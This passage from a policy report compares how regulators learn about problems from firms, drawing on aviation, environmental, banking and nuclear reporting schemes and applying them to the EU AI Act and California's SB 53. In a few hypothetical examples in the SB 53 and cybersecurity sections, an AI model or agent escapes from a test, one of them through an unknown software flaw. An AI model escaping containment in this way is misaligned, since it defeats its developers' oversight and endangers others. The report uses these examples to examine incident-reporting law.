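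The FDA also has a way to address Upstart's problem. Since 2022, federal law has expressly allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make to a device. For AI software, the plan also explains how the company will test each change and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

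The maker of the stroke software might plan to extend it to two more brands of scanner. Its plan requires the software to detect at least 95% of strokes in a test on 500 scans from each brand. If the updated software detects 96% on one brand and 93% on the other, the company can release it only for the first. If the company also wants the software to detect brain tumours, it needs a new application, because the plan covers only the added scanner brands.

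In February 2020, before the 2022 law, the FDA accepted such a plan for future modifications when it authorised Caption Health software that guides nurses and other users through a heart ultrasound. The approach works best where the regulator and the company can express "safe enough" as a test result. They would find it much harder to agree in advance on a pass mark for whether a general-purpose model could help someone build a weapon, because researchers still disagree about how to test for that.

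Response times do not show whether pre-submissions lead to better devices. Careful companies may be more likely to ask for advice, which would make the meetings look more effective than they are. Companies with unusual or risky devices may also ask more often, which would make the meetings look less effective than they are.

### British trials in hospitals and banks

Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock for products that do not fit its existing rules well. A pilot that ended in 2025 included five technologies. One predicts which patients with chronic lung disease will deteriorate, another answers clinicians' questions from official guidelines, and a third tracks how other AI tools perform in hospitals. The regulator wanted to learn how a manufacturer should detect invented answers, explain a prediction to a doctor and monitor a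 product after release.

The company that answers clinicians' questions, for instance, has to decide which errors count as a malfunction that it should report. It can show the MHRA examples and ask which ones count. Taking part may give the company a much better idea of what evidence it needs, but it does not authorise the company to sell the product, which must still pass the ordinary assessment. The MHRA chose seven more technologies for a second phase. Twelve selected products are enough to find gaps in the rules but too few to show that the Airlock makes devices safer.

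The FCA's AI Live Testing is for financial firms that are ready to use an AI system with customers. The first group, announced in December 2025, had seven firms, including Monzo, NatWest and Santander. The FCA applies existing duties to AI and has not written separate rules. One of these, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The tests help a firm work out what a "good outcome" means when, say, an AI assistant answers questions about debt. NatWest and Santander are large banks with compliance departments, so their success would be weak evidence that a small lender could do the same.

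These banks are deployers even when they build some of the software. They can see whether customers misunderstand an answer, whether staff override the system and which complaints follow. A developer testing the same model in its laboratory would miss most of this.

### Deployers and the rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers to assess for themselves how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who may be affected, what harm it could do, how staff will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

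A city council that wants software to rank applications for housing aid could describe the harm as "some families may wait too long". An official might expect the council to also consider whether the software ranks disabled applicants or recent immigrants lower, and how they could complain. The Act does not specify how detailed the answer must be. The developer can explain the software's error rates, but only the council knows how many staff will check the rankings and what happens to families it turns away.

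The AI Office published a draft template for these assessments on 16 November 2026, with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that the template turns the list in Article 27 into questions and comes with a notice on who must complete it and when. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the national authority.

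Until 4 December, deployers could also volunteer to apply the draft to one of their own systems. If there are too many volunteers, the AI Office may select a balanced group by type of use, size, sector and country. The trial could reveal problems that written comments miss, such as a question that the council can't answer because the developer has not given it the information. But a deployer with the time to volunteer probably has more expertise than most, so a form that works in the trial may still be too difficult for a small town with no data specialist. Volunteers also get no credit under Article 27 for taking part, and an official can later find their assessments inadequate.

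The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has also released a free desktop program that rates four risk indicators for each right a system could affect (Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). A deployer can use it to think through a case now, but will have to transfer the results to the Commission's template later. Some of that work may be wasted if the program and the template divide risks differently.

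### More time, less pressure

Nobody has to complete a rights assessment yet because legislators postponed most high-risk duties in 2026. The duties for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and will now apply on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will follow on 2 August 2028. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline.

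Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Without the others, firms would have had to decide largely for themselves what general words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" required.

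The delay gives firms, deployers and officials time to try out interpretations before a mistake can lead to a fine. It also weakens the main attraction of a sandbox, which is relief from fines, because a firm can't be fined for breaking a high-risk duty until that duty applies. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A firm could therefore gain more by releasing its product before December 2027 than by spending six months in a sandbox.

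The timetable is still tight for firms in countries that wait until the deadline of 2 August 2027 to open a sandbox, because the first duties apply only four months later. If the authority takes the full three months to answer an application, a developer of hiring software will have one month to agree a plan, run the test and act on the advice, while a maker of medical devices will have nine months.

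### Trying out a law before it passes

Companies can also test a rule while legislators are still writing it. Open Loop, a programme run by Meta, has organised several such trials. In an early one, ten European companies used their own products to try out a draft procedure for assessing the risks of automated decisions. In 2022, more than 50 companies examined requirements from the Commission's proposal for the AI Act and explained how they understood them and whether they could comply.

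Participants in the larger trial thought most of the requirements were feasible but wanted more guidance. They objected to a demand that training data be "free of errors and complete", a standard no large data set meets. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". Governments and members of the European Parliament heard the same objection from many others, so the trial may have had no influence on the change.

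The companies gave useful evidence about which words confused them, but they had a reason to describe expensive duties as unrealistic, and nobody checked whether the firms that called a requirement feasible could meet it. Meta also had an interest in the outcome because the Act would regulate its products. An official could reasonably accept a finding that engineers read "complete" in three different ways and still want independent advice on how strict the rule should be.

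### From one case to a general rule

When one firm gets an answer in a sandbox, other firms benefit only if someone shares it. In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) trace how this could happen under the AI Act. The "bathtub" is a diagram by the sociologist James Coleman, which explains a change in society by showing how social conditions affect what individuals do and how their actions combine.

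In the paper's version, the Commission is at the top and uses the law to put pressure on developers and deployers at the bottom. As they change their products and tests, they learn which requirements are unclear or impractical. A single firm's experience is not enough to change a rule, so bodies in the middle, such as national authorities, the AI Board, the AI Office and standards organisations, have to collect the cases and pass the lessons up. Many of these bodies also enforce the rules or give advice, so the officials who hear about a firm's problem may also judge the firm.

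The start-up with the hiring software might discover that its model works badly for people returning from parental leave, because the three employers had hired very few of them. It would then add data from two more employers. The national authority would record this in the exit report and mention it in its annual report to the AI Office. If several countries report the same problem, a standards body could require developers to check how their models treat applicants with career gaps, or the Commission could add the point to its guidance. To change the statute, the Commission would have to persuade the Parliament and the Council.

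Deckenbrunnen and colleagues pay particular attention to "boundary negotiating artifacts", the documents and tools that help people with different training work on the same question. In a test report, for example, the start-up's engineer reads a table of error rates as a list of things to fix, while a lawyer reads it as evidence of whether the data were "sufficiently representative". By arguing over what the table should include, they also work out what the legal phrase means for this product.

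The paper concludes that some legal uncertainty is necessary, because officials who fixed a detailed test too early would stop learning from cases that it did not fit. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the same feature of the Act as a weakness, because perpetual experimentation makes the law less stable. Both can be right, depending on who bears the cost. A large bank can afford to revise its tests each year as the guidance changes, but a start-up with money for only one round of testing might prefer a mediocre rule that stays the same.

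*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* is a theoretical analysis, so it explains how lessons could spread but doesn't measure how often they do. Marcelin reports one encouraging case in Spain, where the AI authority, AESIA, drew on its first experience with the 12 systems to publish guidelines in December 2025 that firms outside the sandbox can read. Member states also compared their sandbox experience at the AI Board's November 2026 meeting, according to Uuk.

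Lessons from other countries' sandboxes will take longer to arrive. A national authority must send its first annual report one year after its sandbox opens and put the report or an abstract online. If a country opens its sandbox on the August 2027 deadline, its first report will be due in August 2028, eight months after the duties for hiring software begin and in the same month that the duties for medical devices begin.

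## Which protections let firms tell regulators about problems?

Five protections can make a firm more willing to tell regulators about a problem: lower penalties, limits on who may see the information, limits on what anyone may use it to prove, the removal of names, and an independent go-between that receives the report instead of the enforcer. As an example of lower penalties, a firm that keeps to the terms of an AI Act sandbox can describe a problem without risking a fine under the Act, but anyone the problem has harmed can still sue.

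No single protection covers every loss. For example, a developer might give outside evaluators five days with a model instead of the recommended twenty. If the AI Office kept the developer's report of this confidential, competitors wouldn't learn of it from the report, but the office could still fine the developer. If the law barred the office from using the report as evidence, officials might prove the same fact from the evaluators' emails. And reducing the fine wouldn't stop customers from leaving.

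| Protection | Loss it prevents | Loss it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Leaks to competitors, journalists and some plaintiffs | A penalty from the regulator that receives the report |
| Limits on use | Defeat in court because of the report itself | Bad publicity, and a case that rests on other evidence |
| Reduced penalty | Some or all of the fine | Lawsuits and lost business |
| Removal of identity | Blame, if readers can't guess the source | All the usual losses, if the details give the source away |
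| Independent go-between | The enforcer learning of the problem from the report | Whatever the enforcer finds out for itself |

Lawmakers can limit the use of a document without keeping it secret. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, publishes its accident reports, but federal law bars people who sue for damages from using the board's conclusions as evidence. They can still use the facts its investigators collected. This lets the public learn what went wrong without the board's opinion deciding at trial whether the airline was at fault.

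### Pilots who report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were free to descend. Another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning did not reach other airlines. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), traces the American reporting scheme to the investigation of the crash, which revealed how little people in aviation told one another.

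The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can suspend them, launched its safety reporting scheme in April 1975. By August it had agreed that NASA, which makes no rules for pilots and can't punish them, would receive the reports instead. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that NASA's role would ensure anonymity and so bring in more information.

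Suppose a pilot descends below her assigned altitude. She reports it to NASA on a form with her name on a strip at the top. NASA's staff first check whether the report describes an accident or a crime. If it describes neither, they stamp the strip with the date, send it back to her as a receipt and keep no copy. They then delete anything in the report that could identify her or anyone else. The FAA does not ask for the report and cannot use it against her.

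The FAA may still learn about the descent from radar and find that she broke the rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she shows that she reported the event within 10 days. The breach must also have been inadvertent and not reveal a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. The scheme therefore combines all five protections, but offers none for crimes or accidents. NASA tells people not to send it reports of these, and forwards any it receives to the authorities with the sender's name attached.

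The scheme received about 400 reports a month in its early days. By 2023 it was receiving 8,841 a month, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA's *CALLBACK*, the scheme's newsletter, now reports more than 10,000 a month and over 2.3 million since the scheme began.

These numbers show that pilots use the scheme, perhaps partly because a report protects their licences, but they do not measure how many crashes it has prevented. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), a study of environmental self-reporting, quotes government auditors who found in 2004 that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme to measure the scheme's effectiveness.

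The FAA forgoes civil penalties when a company finds, discloses and promptly corrects its own violation, according to AIN's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023). This protects companies through leniency rather than anonymity, since they must tell the agency directly and explain how they will prevent a repeat.

### Polluters who turn themselves in

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered a similar bargain since 1995. It divides a civil penalty into a "gravity" amount, which reflects how serious the violation is, and an amount that recovers what the firm gained by not complying. Under its audit policy, the EPA waives the whole gravity amount if a firm meets nine conditions. The firm must find the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system that goes beyond any monitoring the law requires. It must also find the violation before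 a regulator or third party would probably have exposed it. It must then tell the agency within 21 days, normally fix the problem within 60, prevent a recurrence and cooperate. Repeat violations do not qualify, nor do those that cause serious harm or may have created an imminent danger.

Suppose a factory's penalty would be $400,000 for the seriousness of its violation and $100,000 for the money it saved by not complying. If the factory reports the violation and meets every condition, it pays at most $100,000. If it meets every condition except systematic discovery, because an employee noticed the problem by chance, the EPA cuts the $400,000 by 75% and the factory pays up to $200,000 in total. If it stays silent and an inspector finds the violation, it may pay the full $500,000.

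The policy does not protect firms from other losses. Neighbours can still sue, and the EPA's online portal does not accept confidential business information. For many disclosures, the portal issues only an acknowledgement, and if the agency later considers enforcement, it decides then whether the firm qualifies for leniency. A firm may therefore disclose a violation without knowing whether it will receive leniency. Even so, EPA's *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026) reports 538 disclosures or agreements with new owners in fiscal 2025, covering 957 facilities.

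Most of the violations that firms disclose may be minor. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) examined 137 cases from 1994 to 1999, with about 3,400 violations. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations disclosed under the EPA's audit policy, but only 17% of those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. In one case, the telephone company GTE failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites, which the EPA counted as 511 violations. A missing report can matter, for instance to firefighters who need to know what is in a building, but the fines in audit policy cases, before any reduction, were also lower than in ordinary cases.

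Toffel and Short studied what firms did after they disclosed their own violations. Their matched sample included 19,986 facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, of which 688 had disclosed violations. They matched each of the 688 with facilities in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in the two previous years.

After disclosure, abnormal toxic releases, such as those from ruptured tanks, fell by 20% relative to the matched facilities. This was about 0.35 fewer releases a year, from an average of 1.7. Inspections also fell, by 17%. Most of the improvement came from facilities with clean records, where releases fell by 23%. Releases fell by 7% among past violators, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance, and inspections of these facilities did not fall significantly.

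Matching makes the comparison fairer but can't rule out other explanations. A plant that had just hired a better environmental manager might both disclose more and spill less. The facilities also reported their own releases, so some of the apparent improvement could come from poor reporting. In a sample of Michigan hazardous-waste producers, auditing had no significant effect on long-term compliance. In the published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that disclosers did improve and had earned the lighter scrutiny. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that firms with poor records were much less likely to keep their promises to police themselves.

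These studies suggest that when a firm with a clean record reports its own violations, a regulator can take this as a good sign, but it should keep inspecting a firm with a bad record even after that firm reports violations. Most AI developers have hardly any record with a safety regulator, so officials can't yet use past compliance to distinguish between them.

### Which protection makes firms confess?

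Some American states went further than the EPA in the 1990s. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe laws that kept audit documents out of court or gave immunity to firms that reported and corrected violations; many did both. The EPA objected to "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take back regulatory powers from states that adopted such policies.

This variation let researchers compare two protections. *Turning Themselves In*, an earlier working paper by Short and Toffel, found some evidence that immunity encouraged firms to disclose, but no evidence that legal privilege for audits did. Firms were also more likely to disclose if they had recently faced an inspection or enforcement action. Firms may care less about keeping audits secret than about what happens to them if they disclose and how likely they are to be caught if they don't.

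More leniency is not always better. The Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship (2013) summarised research on manufacturers in which reduced penalties lowered pollution, while immunity generally raised it. A theoretical model in Stafford (2008) suggests a possible reason. In the model, firms look harder for accidental breaches and fix more of them if regulators reward self-policing with gentler future enforcement, but under some conditions a firm may use self-policing as a substitute for deliberate compliance. For example, an AI developer might admit small reporting errors to seem cooperative while continuing to save money on security.

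### Secrets between banks and their supervisors

Bank supervisors depend more on secrecy than on leniency. An examiner reads loan files and internal audits and may ask for the legal advice behind a risky decision. In the United States, the examiner's report and the bank's rating are "confidential supervisory information". The bank generally can't publish them without permission, and the Freedom of Information Act lets the agency withhold them.

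Congress also protects banks from the risk that other firms face under *Pacific Pictures*. Since 2006, a bank has been able to give a privileged document to its federal supervisor without losing the privilege against anyone else. With the same protection, an AI developer could show the AI Office or a California official its lawyer's memo on "adequate" testing and still withhold it from future plaintiffs.

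The supervisor can still act on what it reads by fining the bank or restricting its business. A court can also override the confidentiality of an examiner's opinions if plaintiffs show a strong enough need, and purely factual material gets less protection. Banks still talk to supervisors because examiners can inspect them on site, so silence gains them little. Researchers cannot easily measure how much confidentiality adds to this, because it covers nearly every bank and there is no comparison group.

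### Peer review at nuclear plants

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years. They watch operators at work, review maintenance and training, and grade the plant. The utility's managers get the detailed findings. Chief executives have learned one another's grades at private meetings, and the industry's mutual insurer has used the grades to help set premiums.

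INPO is a go-between that knows every participant's identity. It spares utilities public embarrassment, but can embarrass their chief executives in front of people whose opinions they care about. Utilities accept this partly because an accident at one plant could close the others.

INPO gave some of its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the agency not release them. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the agency could refuse public-records requests for commercial information that a company had supplied voluntarily and would not normally publish. The ruling gives firms a reason to volunteer information before an agency demands it.

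The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, criticised the plant's management for years without getting an adequate response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's directors, and senior executives left. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) attributes INPO's influence partly to the regulator's power to close a plant. American reactors became more reliable during the 1980s, but the commission had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the improvement can't be credited to INPO alone.

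### What AI law protects today

The AI Act relies mainly on secrecy. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only strictly necessary data, and must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. Officials may still exchange information with one another, warn the public, and share confidential material with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

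Article 78 does not stop the AI Office from fining a developer based on the developer's own report. A developer can ask for a smaller fine because it cooperated, but the Act has no published discounts like the EPA's, so the developer can't calculate how much reporting a problem would reduce its fine.

California's SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the state's public-records law: developers' reports of critical safety incidents, their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, and reports by protected employees. Journalists therefore can't obtain them with a records request. But state officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The exemption doesn't prevent the attorney general from suing on the basis of a report.

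The exemption is also weakest where a firm has the most choice about whether to report. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. If a model escapes from a test and a firewall stops it before it hurts anyone, the developer may have no duty to report it, unless another part of the definition applies. Other developers could learn a great deal from the near miss, but a voluntary account of it might not count as an incident report under the statute. If it doesn't, the firm would have to rely on the ordinary exceptions to the public-records law.

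### A cyber law that keeps expiring

The United States has given stronger protection to companies that share information about cyberattacks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shielded these companies from liability, gave them antitrust protection, exempted the information they shared from public-records requests and restricted how regulators could use it. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), a post from the law firm Wiley, adds that companies did not waive legal privilege by sharing information.

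The law expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but it lapsed again for several days at the end of January 2026, according to JD Supra's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*. On 3 February, President Trump signed a retroactive renewal that ran until 30 September 2026. Before that date, the Senate voted 90 to 6 for another short extension, but the House still had to agree, according to Bright Defense's *CISA 2015 Faces September 30 Expiration*. Without a further renewal, the protections ended on 30 September. A developer has to check whether they are in force on the day it shares something, so few general counsels would build a reporting programme around them.

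Even when fully in force, the law covers only part of what AI regulators want to know. It protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", such as a description of a software flaw or an attacker's methods, and of defensive measures against them. If an AI agent broke out of a test through an unknown flaw, the developer could share a description of the flaw. The law would probably not cover an account of why the agent tried to escape, or a finding that a model could help someone make a virus.

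### The Frontier Model Forum and the 2024 proposals

Developers can also tell one another about problems. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. For example, one company might warn the others about a new way to bypass safeguards before criminals try it on their models.

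The agreement gives members contractual secrecy, but a court order can override it. It can't reduce a fine, and it can't protect members from antitrust claims if they start discussing release dates. It also doesn't require them to tell a regulator about problems. The Forum could become something like INPO if it inspected and graded its members, but INPO had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant.

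The Forum resembles one part of the reporting system that Kolt and colleagues proposed in April 2024. Under their principle of reciprocity, only developers that contribute safety information would receive it from others. Competitors and outside experts could get reports with the developer's name removed, while trusted officials would see who sent them. A developer could also choose which government bodies to tell about a dangerous capability, for example by sending a finding about viruses only to biosecurity specialists.

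The paper also suggested a refundable bond. Suppose a developer pays in €10 million and gets back €2 million after each year of honest participation. If it hides an incident in the third year, it loses the remaining €6 million. That loss would not be enough to persuade the developer in the earlier example, which stood to lose €15 million by speaking, so a bond would work better alongside protection from lawsuits. Kolt and colleagues proposed providing that protection through liability safe harbours like those in environmental and financial regulation, with penalties for developers that misreport.

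| Proposal from 2024 | Closest arrangement in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Report incidents and test results to government | The AI Act and SB 53 require some of this |
| Share safety information with developers that do the same | The Frontier Model Forum's agreement, for members only |
| Give independent experts comparable information | The EU's Scientific Panel advises officials, but outside experts have no general right to see reports |
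| Remove names from reports that circulate | California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027 |
| Protect reporting firms from liability | Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has a general safe harbour |
| Penalise misreporting | Both laws do |
| Hold a refundable bond | Neither law has one |

Lawmakers have adopted the proposal's duties more readily than its protections. This makes sense for serious incidents, since a developer should not need a reward for reporting a death. But the duties mostly don't cover near misses or uncertain interpretations of a rule, which a regulator would most like to hear about early.

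### Staff who speak when the firm does not

Protections for firms don't help regulators learn of problems if managers decide to stay silent, so regulators also invite employees to report. The AI Office opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report a suspected breach of the AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language. The system encrypts the report and gives the sender a secure inbox, so officials can ask follow-up questions without learning the sender's identity.

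Anonymity doesn't protect someone who reports a fact that only three people knew, so the law also has to deal with retaliation. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. If an employer punishes someone who reported with reasonable grounds, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. Protection for going to the press is narrower and applies, for instance, when officials have failed to act or the danger is imminent. An engineer in San Francisco can also write to the AI Office, but may struggle to enforce European rights against an American employer.

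That engineer can look to SB 53 instead. It requires large developers to update anonymous reporters every month on how the company is handling their concerns, and to brief directors and officers at least quarterly. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. But these rights cover only staff who work on risk, so a salesperson who overhears that a safety test was faked would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

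Whistleblowers can also change what a firm gains by staying silent. In the earlier example, the silent developer thought it had a 10% chance of getting caught, and it would have reported the problem if it had thought the chance was just over 15%. A reporting channel that employees trust could easily raise the chance that much. It might also lead a secretive company to tell fewer of its staff about problems, which would leave fewer people able to fix them.

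### What protection can hide

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. Its customers and shareholders could not see them, because bank supervision is confidential. Officials had known about some of the problems for more than a year without getting them fixed, and confidentiality had protected both the bank and its supervisors from criticism.

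The argument for keeping warnings private is weaker for AI than for banking, where defenders of the system can say that publishing them might have started a run on the bank earlier. If a developer privately reports that its model gives dangerous advice about children's medicines, a hospital that isn't told will keep using it. A parent whose child was harmed may never learn that the developer knew. People have good reason to resent a law that helps a company tell regulators about a danger without telling those affected.

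One reply is to keep the protection narrow, as EU competition law does. A member of a price-fixing cartel can confess to the Commission in return for immunity or a lower fine, and national courts can't order anyone to give that confession to the cartel's victims. The victims can still sue and obtain emails and other documents that existed before the investigation. A similar rule for AI would protect the letter in which a developer explained its five-day test, but not the test results, the evaluators' complaints or the incident logs, even if the developer attached them to the letter.

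Lawmakers can also refuse to protect deliberate breaches, as the FAA does. This works well for a pilot who misreads an instrument, but it is harder to apply to a company's reading of a rule, because companies usually choose their testing periods on purpose. The developer might have chosen five days because it thought that was enough, or because it knew it was not and wanted to beat a competitor. Excluding every conscious decision would leave the developer unprotected in both cases. Excluding only firms that knew they were breaking the rule, or did not care, would protect the honest mistake, but officials would then need evidence of what managers believed at the time.

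A third reply is to delay publication instead of preventing it. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. A regulator could do the same with a weakness in a model's safeguards, since publishing it immediately would help attackers. Warnings to people who are in danger now should not be delayed. The hospital in the example needs a warning the same day, even if the technical explanation has to wait. California's anonymised annual summaries will help to spot trends but will come far too late to serve as such warnings.

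The AI Act permits this approach because Article 78 allows officials to issue warnings. But the Act does not specify how long a developer's report will stay private or what will eventually become public. Published rules on both would help firms decide whether to report problems and would let the public know when to ask questions.

### Why AI developers can't simply copy the pilots

The aviation scheme receives more than 10,000 reports a month, which makes it hard to identify the pilot in any one of them. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, and the details of an incident often identify the company. If a report mentions an escape from a cybersecurity test, and only two of five developers ran such a test that month, a reader has an even chance of guessing the company from that detail alone. A go-between could remove more details, but readers may not learn much from a report that no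 longer describes the model, the test or the safeguard.

The two schemes would also protect different parties. A pilot mainly fears losing her licence, and the FAA can promise not to take it. A developer may fear private lawsuits and lost customers more than the regulator. No safety agency can protect it from either on its own, and only legislators can limit lawsuits.

Pilots also share settled rules and a common vocabulary. If a pilot leaves her assigned altitude, other pilots know what happened and NASA can compare her report with thousands like it. AI developers still disagree about what counts as a loss of control, and each defines its own risk tiers, so a go-between would first have to get them to describe incidents the same way.

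The separation of NASA from the FAA is easier to copy. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models without power to punish, and another country could legally bar a similar body from passing on the names of those who report to it. The body would need staff who understand frontier models, just as NASA's scheme employs retired pilots and controllers. The confidentiality rule would also need exceptions for crimes and immediate danger.

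Such a scheme might work better for individual engineers than for companies. Thousands of people work on these models, and many will see the same kinds of mistakes. A go-between could hold one engineer's report until engineers at other companies sent similar ones, then publish the shared problem without naming anyone. The wait would protect the engineer. But if the first report described a weakness that attackers had already found, the go-between would have to act immediately and risk revealing who sent it.

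## Does negotiating the meaning of rules improve compliance or weaken the rules?

After a firm tells a regulator about a problem, the two still have to work out what the rule requires. Their discussion may lead the firm to fix more than it had planned, or the regulator to accept less than legislators wanted. Researchers have found examples of both, mostly in industries much older than AI.

### Australian nursing homes

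In 1987 the Australian government took over nursing-home inspection from the states. It dropped the rules about what a home had to provide and set 31 standards for what a home had to achieve, on matters such as health care, privacy and freedom of choice. At least two inspectors, one of them a trained nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in each home and rated it on every standard. They then discussed the ratings with the staff, who could dispute them, and talked through a plan for fixing any failures.

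Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, tested whether managers' experience of this process affected what they did next. Inspectors visited 410 homes and returned to 341, mostly 18 to 20 months later. The researchers scored each home by the number of standards it met. In their main analysis, they examined how the scores of 192 homes changed.

Homes improved more if their managers felt they had some control over the inspection, for instance because the inspectors had listened to them. Praise from inspectors also helped. Homes whose inspectors used it one standard deviation more than average met about 1.5 more of the 31 standards at the second visit. Managers' fear of penalties did not predict better compliance. Neither did their overall sense of fair treatment, although it made them happier with the regulator. If the same is true of AI, a developer's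 praise for the AI Office is poor evidence that the developer follows the rules.

Almost half of the managers thought they had influenced their own ratings, so persuasive managers might have talked inspectors into better scores without improving care. Makkai and Braithwaite doubted this because independent inspectors who rated 50 homes agreed very closely. Individual inspectors therefore probably didn't often give in to managers, though two inspectors could agree because they shared a lenient view of the standard. The researchers asked managers about control only after the second inspection, and a manager whose score had just risen may have remembered the inspectors as better listeners.

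Braithwaite and Makkai (1994), in *Trust and Compliance*, used the same inspections to test whether homes took advantage of inspectors who trusted them. Compliance improved after visits in which managers believed inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. But the inspectors didn't trust everyone equally and intervened more in homes at risk of slipping into poor care, so some of the trusted homes may have been about to improve anyway.

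*Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (Braithwaite, 1994) compared inspection teams with different attitudes to failing nursing homes. Compliance improved significantly after visits by teams that believed in condemning the failure while still treating managers as people who could put it right. It fell after visits by teams that stigmatised managers, and the results for tolerant, understanding teams were in between. Disapproval had a stronger effect where the home and the inspectors depended on each other.

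None of these studies assigned inspectors or methods at random. Nursing homes are much easier to judge than AI models, because an inspector can talk to the residents and see within a day whether they have any privacy. An official who accepts a developer's view of "adequate" testing may wait years to find out whether that view was wrong.

### Small firms and the inspector's list

Yapp and Fairman (2006), in *Factors affecting food safety compliance within small and medium-sized enterprises*, studied caterers in England and Wales. They read the local council's records on each business, interviewed the owner and assessed the premises themselves. Officials thought a business had to keep checking that it complied, while many owners thought they had complied once they had done what the last inspector told them to do.

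The law was meant to make food business owners think for themselves, by requiring them to identify the steps at which food could become unsafe and to control the risks. Some didn't know how, so inspectors gave them checklists, and the owners then regarded the resulting plan as the inspector's responsibility. Advice still seems to have helped, since owners who had attended seminars or received advisory visits had put more of the requirements into practice. But these owners may already have cared more about hygiene.

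A firm can also believe it complies when nobody has agreed that it does. HSE's *Making an impact on SME compliance behaviour* reports on visits to small hairdressers in six English local authorities to check how they handled chemicals, electrical safety and risk assessment. All the hairdressers believed they complied, but formal compliance ranged from 19.5% to 61%. Face-to-face contact did most to close the gap, and college staff who placed trainees in the salons changed some practices even though they weren't enforcers. *Influences on small firm compliance-related behaviour* (Owen, James and colleagues, 2006) surveyed more than 1,000 small British firms and found that inspections were the most important influence on health and safety.

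A start-up that leaves an AI sandbox with a list of corrections could make the caterers' mistake by fixing everything on the list, then retraining its model six months later without checking whether the corrections are still enough. A large developer has lawyers who know that the duty to comply continues, but they may also know how to keep an official focused on the list.

Evidence on businesses outside AI suggests that a regulator can be both firm and fair. Parker and Nielsen, in *The Fels Effect*, studied what Australian businesses thought of the competition regulator, whose chairman, Allan Fels, was famous for attacking offenders in the media. Businesses that saw the regulator as both strong and fair had better attitudes and better systems for managing compliance, though this doesn't prove that they broke the law less often.

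### How a company's procedure can become the law

The nursing-home researchers later worried about "ritualism", in which homes kept perfect paperwork but lost sight of their residents. They made it a main theme of their 2007 book, *Regulating Aged Care*. In *Working Law* (2016), a book about discrimination at work, the American sociologist of law Lauren Edelman went further and argued that courts can come to accept the ritual as compliance. The Treating Customers Fairly case study tested this theory, called legal endogeneity.

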